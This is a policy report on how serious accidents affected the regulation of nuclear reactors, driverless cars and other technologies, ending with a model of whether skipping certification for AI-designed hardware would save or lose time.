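The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 1, closed in 2019 and is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that its owner, Constellation, plans to reconnect it to the grid in 2027. The NRC finished its environmental review in September, but Constellation had also applied for an exemption and three licence changes so that the reactor could run until 2034. The third plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed in August 2020, two months earlier than planned, after a storm damaged it.

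### Why governments changed course together

The main cause of the reversals is more likely to be something these countries all experienced at the same time than fading memory. The interval between restriction and first reversal ranges from five years in South Korea to about 31 in Sweden, yet most of the reversals came between 2022 and 2026. Fukushima is also still widely remembered. An Italian has to be about 57 to have voted in the 1987 referendum, but anyone over 33 was old enough to vote in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

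The most obvious possible cause of the loosening is the rise in fuel prices around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made dependence on imported gas look dangerous. Zampano reports that Italy's government cites energy security, climate targets and growing demand for electricity. Climate policy had encouraged the same change for longer. In 2023, for example, Sweden changed its goal from fully renewable electricity to fully fossil-free electricity, which reactors could help meet.

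In the United States, data centres have mattered more. Two of the three plants now reopening have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for a large, carbon-free supply, according to the Associated Press. Electricity that was too expensive in 2020 became worth buying without any change in safety rules. But this support could weaken. The Financial Times reported that five of the largest American-listed nuclear companies had lost more than $30 billion in value in a year, partly because investors feared that the AI boom was slowing.

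Fading memories of past accidents may still have helped by making it less risky for politicians to respond to these pressures. If so, another serious accident could reverse the mood quickly.

### Reformers, critics and the risk of a backlash

Reformers argue that slow approval also does harm, because every year without new reactors means burning more coal and gas. They can also cite Cohen's complaint that the NRC never withdrew unnecessary requirements. Patrick White, of the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, told Martucci that the commission was examining its whole system for changes that would speed deployment, with "everything done at once".

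That haste is one weakness of the programme, because the NRC must judge dozens of changes at once even though some of them interact. It also may not need all of them. The NRC (2026) has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year, including one for the first high-temperature gas-cooled reactor to receive a permit in nearly 60 years. It did so before most of the overhaul could have taken effect, and better management under existing rules had already produced much of the improvement in speed.

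Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the government is spending money on the wrong things. He told the Associated Press that most American plants were designed for the natural disasters of their time, and that climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He accepts that the owners could safely restore the closed reactors if they set a high enough standard and paid to meet it, but says they are not doing so. Duane Arnold's closure after a storm gives his concern some support, although none of the three plants has restarted yet. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, worries more about culture. She told the Financial Times that Holtec was new to operating reactors and might be under financial and political pressure to hurry.

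Jessica Lovering, who led the international study of reactor construction costs and supports nuclear power, argues that politicised reform could turn the public against the technology. People who distrust the president may also distrust the reactors approved under his orders, even if they are safe. An accident would then look like the result of one party's deregulation, giving the other party a strong reason to reverse it.

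Germany set a precedent when it reversed its 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes, which the opposition had promised to repeal, after Fukushima. By contrast, the ADVANCE Act had overwhelming support from both American parties, and the Trump administration kept paying out the loan for Palisades that the Biden administration had approved. Lovering's warning therefore applies more to the changes that rest on one president's orders, including the pilot and the NRC's deadlines, than to nuclear power in general. A later president could withdraw those orders in a day, though the NRC would need new rulemaking to restore any regulations it had repealed.

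## Driverless cars after serious crashes

No American agency approves a driverless car's software the way the FAA approves an airliner. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. None of those standards covers the software's ability to drive. If a safety defect appears later, the company must recall the cars, which usually means sending them new software.

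The states decide who may operate driverless cars. The federal government does not normally require approval before such a car goes on the road, so a company that launches without it is not bypassing federal review. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and public service, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry paying passengers. Arizona has required much less. A state permit covers one company's operations, so officials can stop that company, or keep its cars off one kind of road, while its rivals continue operating.

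### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several successive failures.

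The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path. When it determined that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would only make an unavoidable crash less severe, and left that braking to the human operator. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

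The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which may have been influenced by drugs.

The evidence of haste is fairly strong. Uber kept two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then cut to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber could check its operators through cameras in the cars but rarely did, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division. Like all test software, Uber's was unfinished, so the main safeguard was an attentive human, which Uber had weakened.

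Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed testing after nine months, on 20 December 2018, with two people in each car and Volvo's braking switched on. The cars kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

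In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The crash had delayed Uber's work and ended its Arizona operation, but the unit was also expensive, and the pandemic had cut demand for Uber's ordinary rides. The crash did not stop driverless cars even in the Phoenix area, where Herzberg died. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public there two months before the sale.

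### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, was expanding quickly in 2023. In August, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in the city while the state DMV investigated.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her at about 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

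But the car then moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, which a human driver would probably not have done. Just before impact, the laser sensors used to locate collisions detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than stay put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map.

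Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff then briefed NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office without mentioning it. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the full incident and wait for questions. A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody explained what they had missed.

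Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day and showed it in full to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. The DMV did not get a copy for ten days, and first learned of the dragging from another agency. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide that week and on 2 November recalled all 950 of its driving systems. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

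Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The firm, which was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators. Cruise accepted its conclusions. In the harsher criminal case that followed, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise left the dragging out of the written report it filed the day after the crash, and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash.

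Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in that case. NHTSA had also fined it $1.5 million, as KSFO, a San Francisco radio station, reports, and the utilities commission had fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a company that had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, figures given in Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

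On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that Cruise was recovering from the crash by then and had cars with safety drivers running in Dallas and Houston. GM had also found some interest among outside investors, but decided the business would still cost more than it wanted to spend.

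### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had already driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

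The problem continued on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that the restriction applies to both the company's public-service and driverless-testing permits. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to freeways. Until then, it plans to keep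 testing there with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incidents and its cars hit nothing.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides across the US. Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists the other affected areas as Phoenix, Miami and Austin in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026. Rides on city streets continued, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

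Later that month Waymo issued another recall, covering 4,488 cars, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the filing contained no final remedy. This second recall for much the same hazard within six months shows a weakness of relying on recalls. The company designs the remedy, and NHTSA does not normally approve it before the cars use it. The state permit was the stronger check, because it let California keep the cars off freeways until Waymo could show they were ready.

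### What Waymo's injury figures can show

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to Waymo's own analysis.

Human drivers would have had hundreds of injury crashes over that distance, so the gap is too large to be explained by luck. The choice of comparison might explain some of it. Waymo decides which human drivers count as comparable and how to adjust for unreported crashes, and it operates new, well-maintained cars in areas it has selected. Outsiders can check part of the analysis because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. Even if the true reduction were half as large, it would be a big improvement.

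The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce about three deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 4 per cent chance of having no deaths over that distance, and could easily have five.

Waymo's cars could also be much safer than human drivers on average and still be bad at recognising a closed lane. Every car runs similar software, so a weakness in one is probably present in thousands. The DMV restricted the cars where they had repeatedly failed and left the city service alone, which is consistent with Waymo's figures.

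### Why two companies fell while the technology grew

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging probably kept its cars off the road for longer. By 2 November 2023, a month after the crash, Cruise had developed software that it said would have kept the car still. But it still had not returned to driverless service when GM withdrew, more than 13 months after the suspension. The DMV had complained that the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, the DMV might still have suspended it, because the injury was serious and the fire engine collision was recent, but Cruise would have had much less trust to rebuild.

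Waymo may have been treated more mildly for reasons other than its candour. Its freeway incidents injured nobody, which alone could explain the narrower restriction. It also had a long record of driverless city service. Uber had no comparable record in 2018, because a human was supposed to be supervising its cars, so the miles they covered were little evidence of how safely the software could drive alone.

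Money explains Uber's and GM's exits better than candour does. The NTSB did not accuse Uber of hiding the facts, and the company made substantial changes after the crash, but it still sold its driverless unit. Uber and GM each had another business to protect and a driverless unit that would need years of further spending. That investment was already hard to justify, and an accident added delay and embarrassment. Waymo had a richer parent that kept funding it.

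Competition made each company easier to replace. California could suspend Cruise without depriving San Francisco of driverless taxis because Waymo also operated there. Waymo's service was evidence that Cruise's failings were not common to all driverless cars. Waymo expanded while Cruise's service was halted, which made GM's investment in Cruise look worse. De Havilland had a similar experience with the Comet, as competitors took most of the market for jet airliners.

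### Rules that stayed and rules that loosened

The crashes led to few lasting federal rules. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. In June 2021 NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes. The NTSB also urged Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. Since 1 March 2018, 17 days before Herzberg died, Arizona had required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a statement of compliance, but it had no process for checking the statements. By late 2019 the NTSB found that the state still had no proper approval process.

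| Rule | Origin | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls for safety defects | Older federal law | Companies have applied it to driving software |
| California permits | Before all three episodes | DMV added a freeway restriction for Waymo in 2026 |
| Federal crash reports | NHTSA order, June 2021 | Loosened in June 2025 |
| Police notices to companies whose cars break traffic rules | California law passed in 2024 | Took effect in July 2026 |
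| Federal exemptions for vehicles that do not meet equipment standards | Older federal law | A programme for imported driverless vehicles opened to American-built ones in 2025 |

The 2025 changes came from a federal government that wanted to speed up the rollout of driverless cars. NHTSA still required companies to report serious crashes but gave them five days instead of one. Cruise's case lends little support to the argument that companies need more time because a report written in a day is likely to contain mistakes. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report, and the company still left it out ten days after the crash. The extra days matter little when a crash is an isolated event, but they matter more when thousands of other cars are running the same software.

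## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below puts the cases side by side. A dash means that the evidence gives no clear answer.

| Case | Hurried? | Approved? | Deaths | Stoppage | Rules that stayed | Firm or programme | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | Yes | Certified after one trial flight | 48 | Permanent | — | Cancelled ten months later | British airships ended |
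| Hindenburg, 1937 | — | — | 36 | Permanent | Lifting gas must not burn | Last airship scrapped in 1940 | Passenger airships ended |
| Comet, 1954 | Slightly | Yes | 56 | 10 weeks, then about 4½ years | Full-scale fatigue tests | Lost its lead | Jets flourished |
| SL-1, 1961 | Little sign | By its owner | 3 | None across the programme | One-stuck-rod rule | Ran into the 1970s | Army reactors closed, mainly over cost |
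| Apollo 1, 1967 | Yes | By NASA itself | 3 | 20 months | Safer cabins and hatches | Reached the Moon in 1969 | Continued |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No sign | Yes | 0 | 17 months for full-power licences | Training, emergency plans, inspectors | Undamaged unit restarted in 1985 | No US orders for almost 30 years |
| Challenger, 1986 | In operation | By NASA itself | 7 | 32 months | No ordinary commercial satellites on the Shuttle | Shuttle resumed | Uncrewed rockets gained customers |
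| Chernobyl, 1986 | Possibly | — | About 30 within months | Varied by country | International notification | Last unit closed in 2000 | Slower growth |
| Concorde, 2000 | No | Yes | 113 | 15 months | — | Retired in 2003 | No successor |
| Columbia, 2003 | In operation | By NASA itself | 7 | 30 months | Heat-shield checks in orbit | Shuttle retired in 2011 | Capsules took over |
| Transrapid, 2006 | — | — | 23 | — | — | German line cancelled over cost | Continued in Asia |
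| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Yes | 1 from radiation, over 2,000 from evacuation | Over 3 years for nearly all Japanese reactors | New regulator, stricter standards | TEPCO restarted a reactor in 2026 | Closed in Germany, expanded in China |
| SpaceShipTwo, 2014 | — | No design approval required | 1 | 41 months | None | Resumed | Continued |
| Falcon 9, 2015 and 2016 | — | No design approval required | 0 | 6 and 4½ months | — | Resumed | Continued |
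| Uber, 2018 | Yes | No federal approval required | 1 | 9 months | Crash reports, later loosened | Sold its unit | Grew |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes | Yes, after an incomplete review | 346 | 20 months in the US, 46 in China | 2020 certification law | Lost about $20 billion, kept most customers | Continued |
| Titan, 2023 | Yes | No | 5 | Permanent for OceanGate | Hardly any | Halted all operations | Other submersibles continued |
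| Cruise, 2023 | Expanding fast | State permits only | 0 | Driverless service never resumed | — | GM stopped funding it | Grew |
| Waymo, 2026 | — | State permits only | 0 | Freeway rides paused from November 2026 | — | City rides continue | Growing |

Haste played a part in roughly half of these cases, and disregarded warnings were at least as common. Concorde's tyres had failed 57 times, NASA had seen damaged booster seals and falling foam, TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could overwhelm its defences, and people aboard the Titan had heard a loud bang 11 months before it imploded. All these warnings came after the machine entered service, so a slower approval would not have revealed them. They are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Operators of complicated machines see many minor faults, and famous accidents cannot show how often similar faults proved harmless.

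### Few of these machines bypassed approval

These cases provide much more evidence about accidents than about deliberate avoidance of safety checks. The Titan is the only clear case of an owner knowingly going without independent checks. Regulators had approved the Comet, the 737 MAX and the reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, although nobody fully reviewed the MAX's final software. The R101 had a certificate, but officials issued it after a single trial flight of the rebuilt airship. SL-1 and NASA's spacecraft went through safety reviews run by the agencies that owned them. Uber and Cruise did not evade federal approval for their software, because they did not need it.

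Almost every airliner and power reactor has approval, so almost every accident to one involves an approved design, even if approval greatly reduces the risk. Suppose 1,000 approved designs each have a 1 per cent chance of a fatal fault, and 20 unapproved designs each have a 10 per cent chance. On average, ten approved designs and two unapproved ones will fail, so approved designs will account for five-sixths of the failures even though each was ten times safer.

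To measure the real difference, researchers would also have to count the bypasses that ended without an accident, but few people record those. The US Navy has a much better record of judging its own machines than the Atomic Energy Commission or NASA, but three organisations are too few to show why.

### Why some stoppages last for years

The death toll is a poor predictor of how long a stoppage lasts. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody and delayed full-power licences for 17 months, while two crashes that killed 346 people grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. Six other explanations each fit some of the cases.

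A machine is easier to leave idle when there is a substitute. Aeroplanes were about to offer a faster Atlantic crossing when the Hindenburg burned, so travellers lost little when airships never came back. Japan is the main counterexample, because most of its reactors stood idle for years even though it had no easy substitute. A substitute owned by a competitor can instead shorten a stoppage, because a company like SpaceX has to hurry to keep its customers.

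The length of a stoppage seems to depend more on the size of the repair than on the speed of the diagnosis. SpaceX had a short stoppage after a strut broke in 2015, because engineers could find the cause and fix it. Investigators also identified the Comet's fatigue problem within months, but the aircraft stayed out of airline service for more than four years because de Havilland had to redesign it. The Comet's earlier stoppage lasted only ten weeks, although nobody knew the cause at the time.

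Dread, the special fear people have of hazards such as radiation, helps to explain why Germany shut seven reactors within days of an accident on another continent. It does not explain the Army's response to SL-1, a reactor that exploded and killed three men. The Army started up another reactor less than three months later. Perhaps few other people felt they were in danger, because the dead were military staff at a government site in Idaho.

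Organised opponents probably have more influence over whether a stoppage becomes permanent than over how long repairs take. Opponents of the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island kept it from opening commercially. But no movement was trying to abolish jet airliners when the Comet and the MAX were grounded, and Swiss opponents of nuclear power twice lost votes on closing existing plants.

When a technology has few owners, a few decisions can halt its use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the risk in reported driverless-car incidents during the six months before and after 17 events, including three fatal crashes. It found no clear shift, and suggests that companies paused so quickly after a death that their response offset the effect of the shock. Risk did shift significantly for deepfakes, which anonymous users make and spread. The explanation is plausible,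 but three fatal crashes are too few to test it.

When a type of machine has few owners, there are often few of the machines, so recovery from an accident can be slow. Recovery was slow for Virgin Galactic, which had lost its only SpaceShipTwo, but not for SpaceX, which was already building its next rocket.

Trouble before the accident best explains why a technology was abandoned afterwards. Britain's airships could not cover their costs, and Uber's driverless unit was expensive. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) argues that the nuclear industry worldwide was in a similar position before Fukushima. The Comet is an exception, because de Havilland was years ahead of its competitors when it lost the market.

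In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, the published version of her earlier study, Csereklyei (2014) gives the accident more weight. She found that Three Mile Island had a lasting effect on American reactor construction, and concluded that an accident is likely to do lasting damage in the country where it happens. But orders had already collapsed, and since construction starts follow orders, American starts would have fallen anyway.

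For stoppages that do end, the number of parties that must agree to a restart may matter as much as any of these six factors. China's government could end its pause on its own, while a Japanese restart depended on the regulator, local governments and sometimes the courts. A stoppage lasts at least as long as the repairs, and getting permission to restart can add years. This conclusion is tentative because, with fewer than 20 cases and seven possible explanations, some explanations will fit by chance.

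### The accidents that people forget

Famous accidents are a biased sample, and the forgotten ones far outnumber them. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles a database of 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities from 1946 to 2014, each of which killed somebody or caused at least $50,000 of damage. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost. Few people outside the industry could name more than three or four of the others.

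Some little-known accidents still led to lasting rules. Wheatley and colleagues repeat an industry executive's account that, after operators lost control of EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, designers had to ensure that a rise in a working reactor's power would slow the chain reaction rather than speed it up. The executive also credits a 1957 accident at Windscale, in Britain, with establishing the idea of several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Engineers can therefore change a design principle without much public attention, and a search for famous accidents will miss such changes.

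Aviation comes closest to providing a base rate. *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* (Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues, 2006) covers 137 airliner accidents and incidents in the United States or involving American airlines between 1988 and 2003. The researchers asked 14 experts which had led to significant changes in policy, regulation or technology. Six replied and named 26 between them. After checking official records and other evidence, the researchers kept 14, or about 10 per cent of the original 137.

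That rate depends heavily on what counts as an accident. The 137 events included a flight on which volcanic ash stopped all four engines, the crew restarted them and nobody was hurt. Cobb and Primo (2003), in *The Plane Truth*, used a narrower list of 27 crashes from the 1990s. Lagos and colleagues counted ten of those among their 14 milestones, which raises the rate to 37 per cent. Even that may be too high, since Cobb and Primo found that officials often proposed rules after a crash but meaningful change often did not follow.

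The deadliest crashes did not always have the most influence. The 1988 Aloha Airlines accident killed few people but led to seven congressional hearings on ageing aircraft and a law in 1991. The 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427 killed 132 people but led to fewer hearings and fewer regulatory changes.

### When a crisis changes the rules

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some change policy. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that either causes harm or reveals a possible harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand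 how much attention one will attract.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then competed to widen or contain the issue. A disaster can also break a deadlock over an existing proposal, as the Exxon Valdez oil spill did before Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

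Later research by DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, *During Disaster* (2021), reports, however, that many disasters do not set off this kind of mobilisation. Opportunities for reform tend to come from repeated experience of the same problem rather than from single events. The Comet and the MAX fit this well, because authorities let the Comet fly again and the MAX keep flying after one crash, and grounded each after another. Three Mile Island fits less well, since the NRC rewrote its requirements after a single meltdown. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law does not prove anyone has learned from a disaster, because it may only give existing programmes more money.

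*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) contains ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses to these crises ranged from cosmetic gestures to reorganised institutions and stricter standards. The book cannot show how often crises change rules, because Balleisen and colleagues were studying how regulation changes after a crisis and mostly chose cases where it did.

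One of the editors had earlier suggested what separates significant change from the cosmetic kind. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists five conditions:

- The government already wanted a reform that opponents had blocked.
- The harm was severe, with clear victims and villains.
- People believed that something similar could happen to them.
- Somebody offered a persuasive account of what had gone wrong.
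- Similar crises had happened more than once.

The American drug law of 1962 is a good example of a blocked reform, because Senator Kefauver's bill was already pending when thalidomide made the news. The Titan accident had victims and an obvious culprit, but hardly anybody expected to travel in a deep-diving submersible, and the rules barely changed. The list of conditions is less useful for prediction, since almost any accident meets at least one of them.

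Balleisen also notes that change often takes a decade or more. Congress passed its certification law 21 months after the second MAX crash, but the rule on widespread fatigue damage took effect almost 23 years after the Aloha accident. Researchers who count new rules soon after an accident will therefore miss the slower ones. If they count later, they may attribute a rule to the wrong accident, because other events will have happened in between. Lagos and colleagues found that many of the new rules on ageing aircraft came after 1998, by which time the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had drawn attention to the subject again.

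A better test would compare places that had disasters with places that did not. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this for floods, storms and other natural hazards. It measures progress on disaster policy in 85 countries between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. Policy improved in 63 of them, but countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters generally improved no more than the rest. Anyone who studied only the countries with disasters could have credited the disasters with improvements that also happened elsewhere.

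The governments scored their own progress, so the measure is rough. Technological accidents may also have a stronger effect than natural ones, because a regulator can ground an aircraft type or close a reactor but cannot stop a storm.

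## Whether skipping certification for AI-designed hardware would backfire

Most past cases concern one design at a time. If AI systems could design hardware much faster than people do, regulators might face hundreds of new aircraft, reactors and industrial machines at once, and a government might be tempted to skip the usual approval. Whether that would save time depends on how likely an accident is, how much other hardware it would take out of use, and for how long.

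### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Discoveries get harder to find, and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, but in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

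Hardware would advance more slowly than mathematics or software, because engineers have to build and test it. In the paper's forecast, simulations, better-chosen experiments and eventually robots overcome much of this delay. The forecast also includes an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots and output no longer depends on the number of human workers.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated the speed of such growth from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. By this estimate, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The first doubling, starting from today's economy, would take several years. Binder assumes no new technology, so this growth could come from making more copies of machines that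 regulators have already approved. The many new designs would come from faster research, and certification matters most if the forecast is right about those designs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, usually over decades, and that the need for safety slows dangerous uses further. Driverless cars took more than 20 years to develop because companies could expand each round of trials only as quickly as safety allowed. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If they are right, few AI-designed machines will enter use at once, so regulators will not be overwhelmed.

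Their evidence mostly concerns AI that makes decisions while people rely on it. An AI-designed valve may contain no AI, and an engineer can pressure-test it like any other valve. They also say regulation often enforces the limits they describe, and skipping certification would remove that regulation. The United States has already let companies test civilian reactors without an NRC licence, so slow adoption is plausible but not guaranteed.

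### The break-even calculation

Suppose developers put *n* new designs into use, and each has a chance *q* of an accident serious enough to stop the whole class. Each design avoids such an accident with probability 1 − *q*. If the accidents are independent, all *n* designs avoid one with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of a stoppage is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Certification lowers *q* but does not bring it to zero. On average, a bypass loses time when:

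(chance of a stoppage without certification − chance with it) × length of the stoppage > time saved

Suppose a bypass saves four years, a stoppage lasts ten years, and *q* is 0.5 per cent for an uncertified design and 0.05 per cent for a certified one. With 100 designs, the chance of a stoppage is 39.4 per cent without certification and 4.9 per cent with it. Multiplying the difference by ten years gives an expected loss of about 3.5 years, so the bypass still saves about six months overall. With 200 designs, the expected loss is 5.4 years, and the bypass loses more time than it saves. The expected loss equals the four years saved at about 123 designs.

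| Designs | Chance of stoppage, uncertified | Chance of stoppage, certified | Expected loss, 10-year stoppage | Expected loss, 20-month stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| 100 | 39.4% | 4.9% | 3.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 200 | 63.3% | 9.5% | 5.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 500 | 91.8% | 22.1% | 7.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 3.7 years | 0.6 years |

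The loss peaks at about 500 designs and then falls, because with thousands of designs even the certified ones would probably have an accident. At the peak, skipping certification raises the chance of an accident by about 70 percentage points. A single stoppage shorter than about 5.7 years therefore cannot cancel a four-year saving at these accident rates, however many designs there are. Most past stoppages that ended were shorter than that, including the 20-month American grounding of the 737 MAX. In this example, a bypass backfires only if an accident leads to something close to abandonment.

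Nobody knows the real accident rate for AI-designed hardware, and the result depends heavily on it. If certification only halved the rate, from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, the expected loss from a ten-year stoppage with 100 designs would fall from 3.5 years to 1.7. But a bypass may save less than four years, because a careful developer would do much of the testing anyway. If it saved only two years, the expected loss from a ten-year stoppage would cancel the saving at about 51 designs instead of 123.

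The result depends even more on the assumption that one accident stops every design. If an accident stopped only the design that failed, each developer would risk an average of 16 days' delay to save four years. Regulators grounded the MAX but let older 737s and Airbus jets keep flying. After Fukushima, Japan eventually shut down reactors of every type. Skipping certification is therefore much more likely to backfire if officials and the public see "designed by AI" as a single category, as many people see "nuclear", than if they blame only the design that failed.

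### Deaths, lasting rules and repeated accidents

The calculation includes only time, not lives lost or saved. With 100 designs, skipping certification would cause an average of 0.45 extra accidents. If each accident killed 100 people, there would be an average of 45 extra deaths, which a government might find unacceptable however much time skipping certification saved. Earlier use could also save lives, for example if new power stations replaced coal plants.

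It also ignores rules that outlast the stoppage. If a 20-month stoppage leads to rules that add a year to each of the next five generations of a design, the accident causes almost seven years of delay in total. With 100 designs, the expected loss then rises from 0.6 years to 2.3. With 500 designs, it reaches about 4.6 years, more than the bypass saved. Even a fairly short stoppage can therefore make a bypass backfire if the rules that follow add enough delay.

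The calculation counts only the first accident, so repeated accidents could make the expected loss larger. If every accident brought a separate ten-year stoppage and none overlapped, the expected loss with 100 designs would be 4.5 years instead of 3.5, which would turn the bypass into a net loss.

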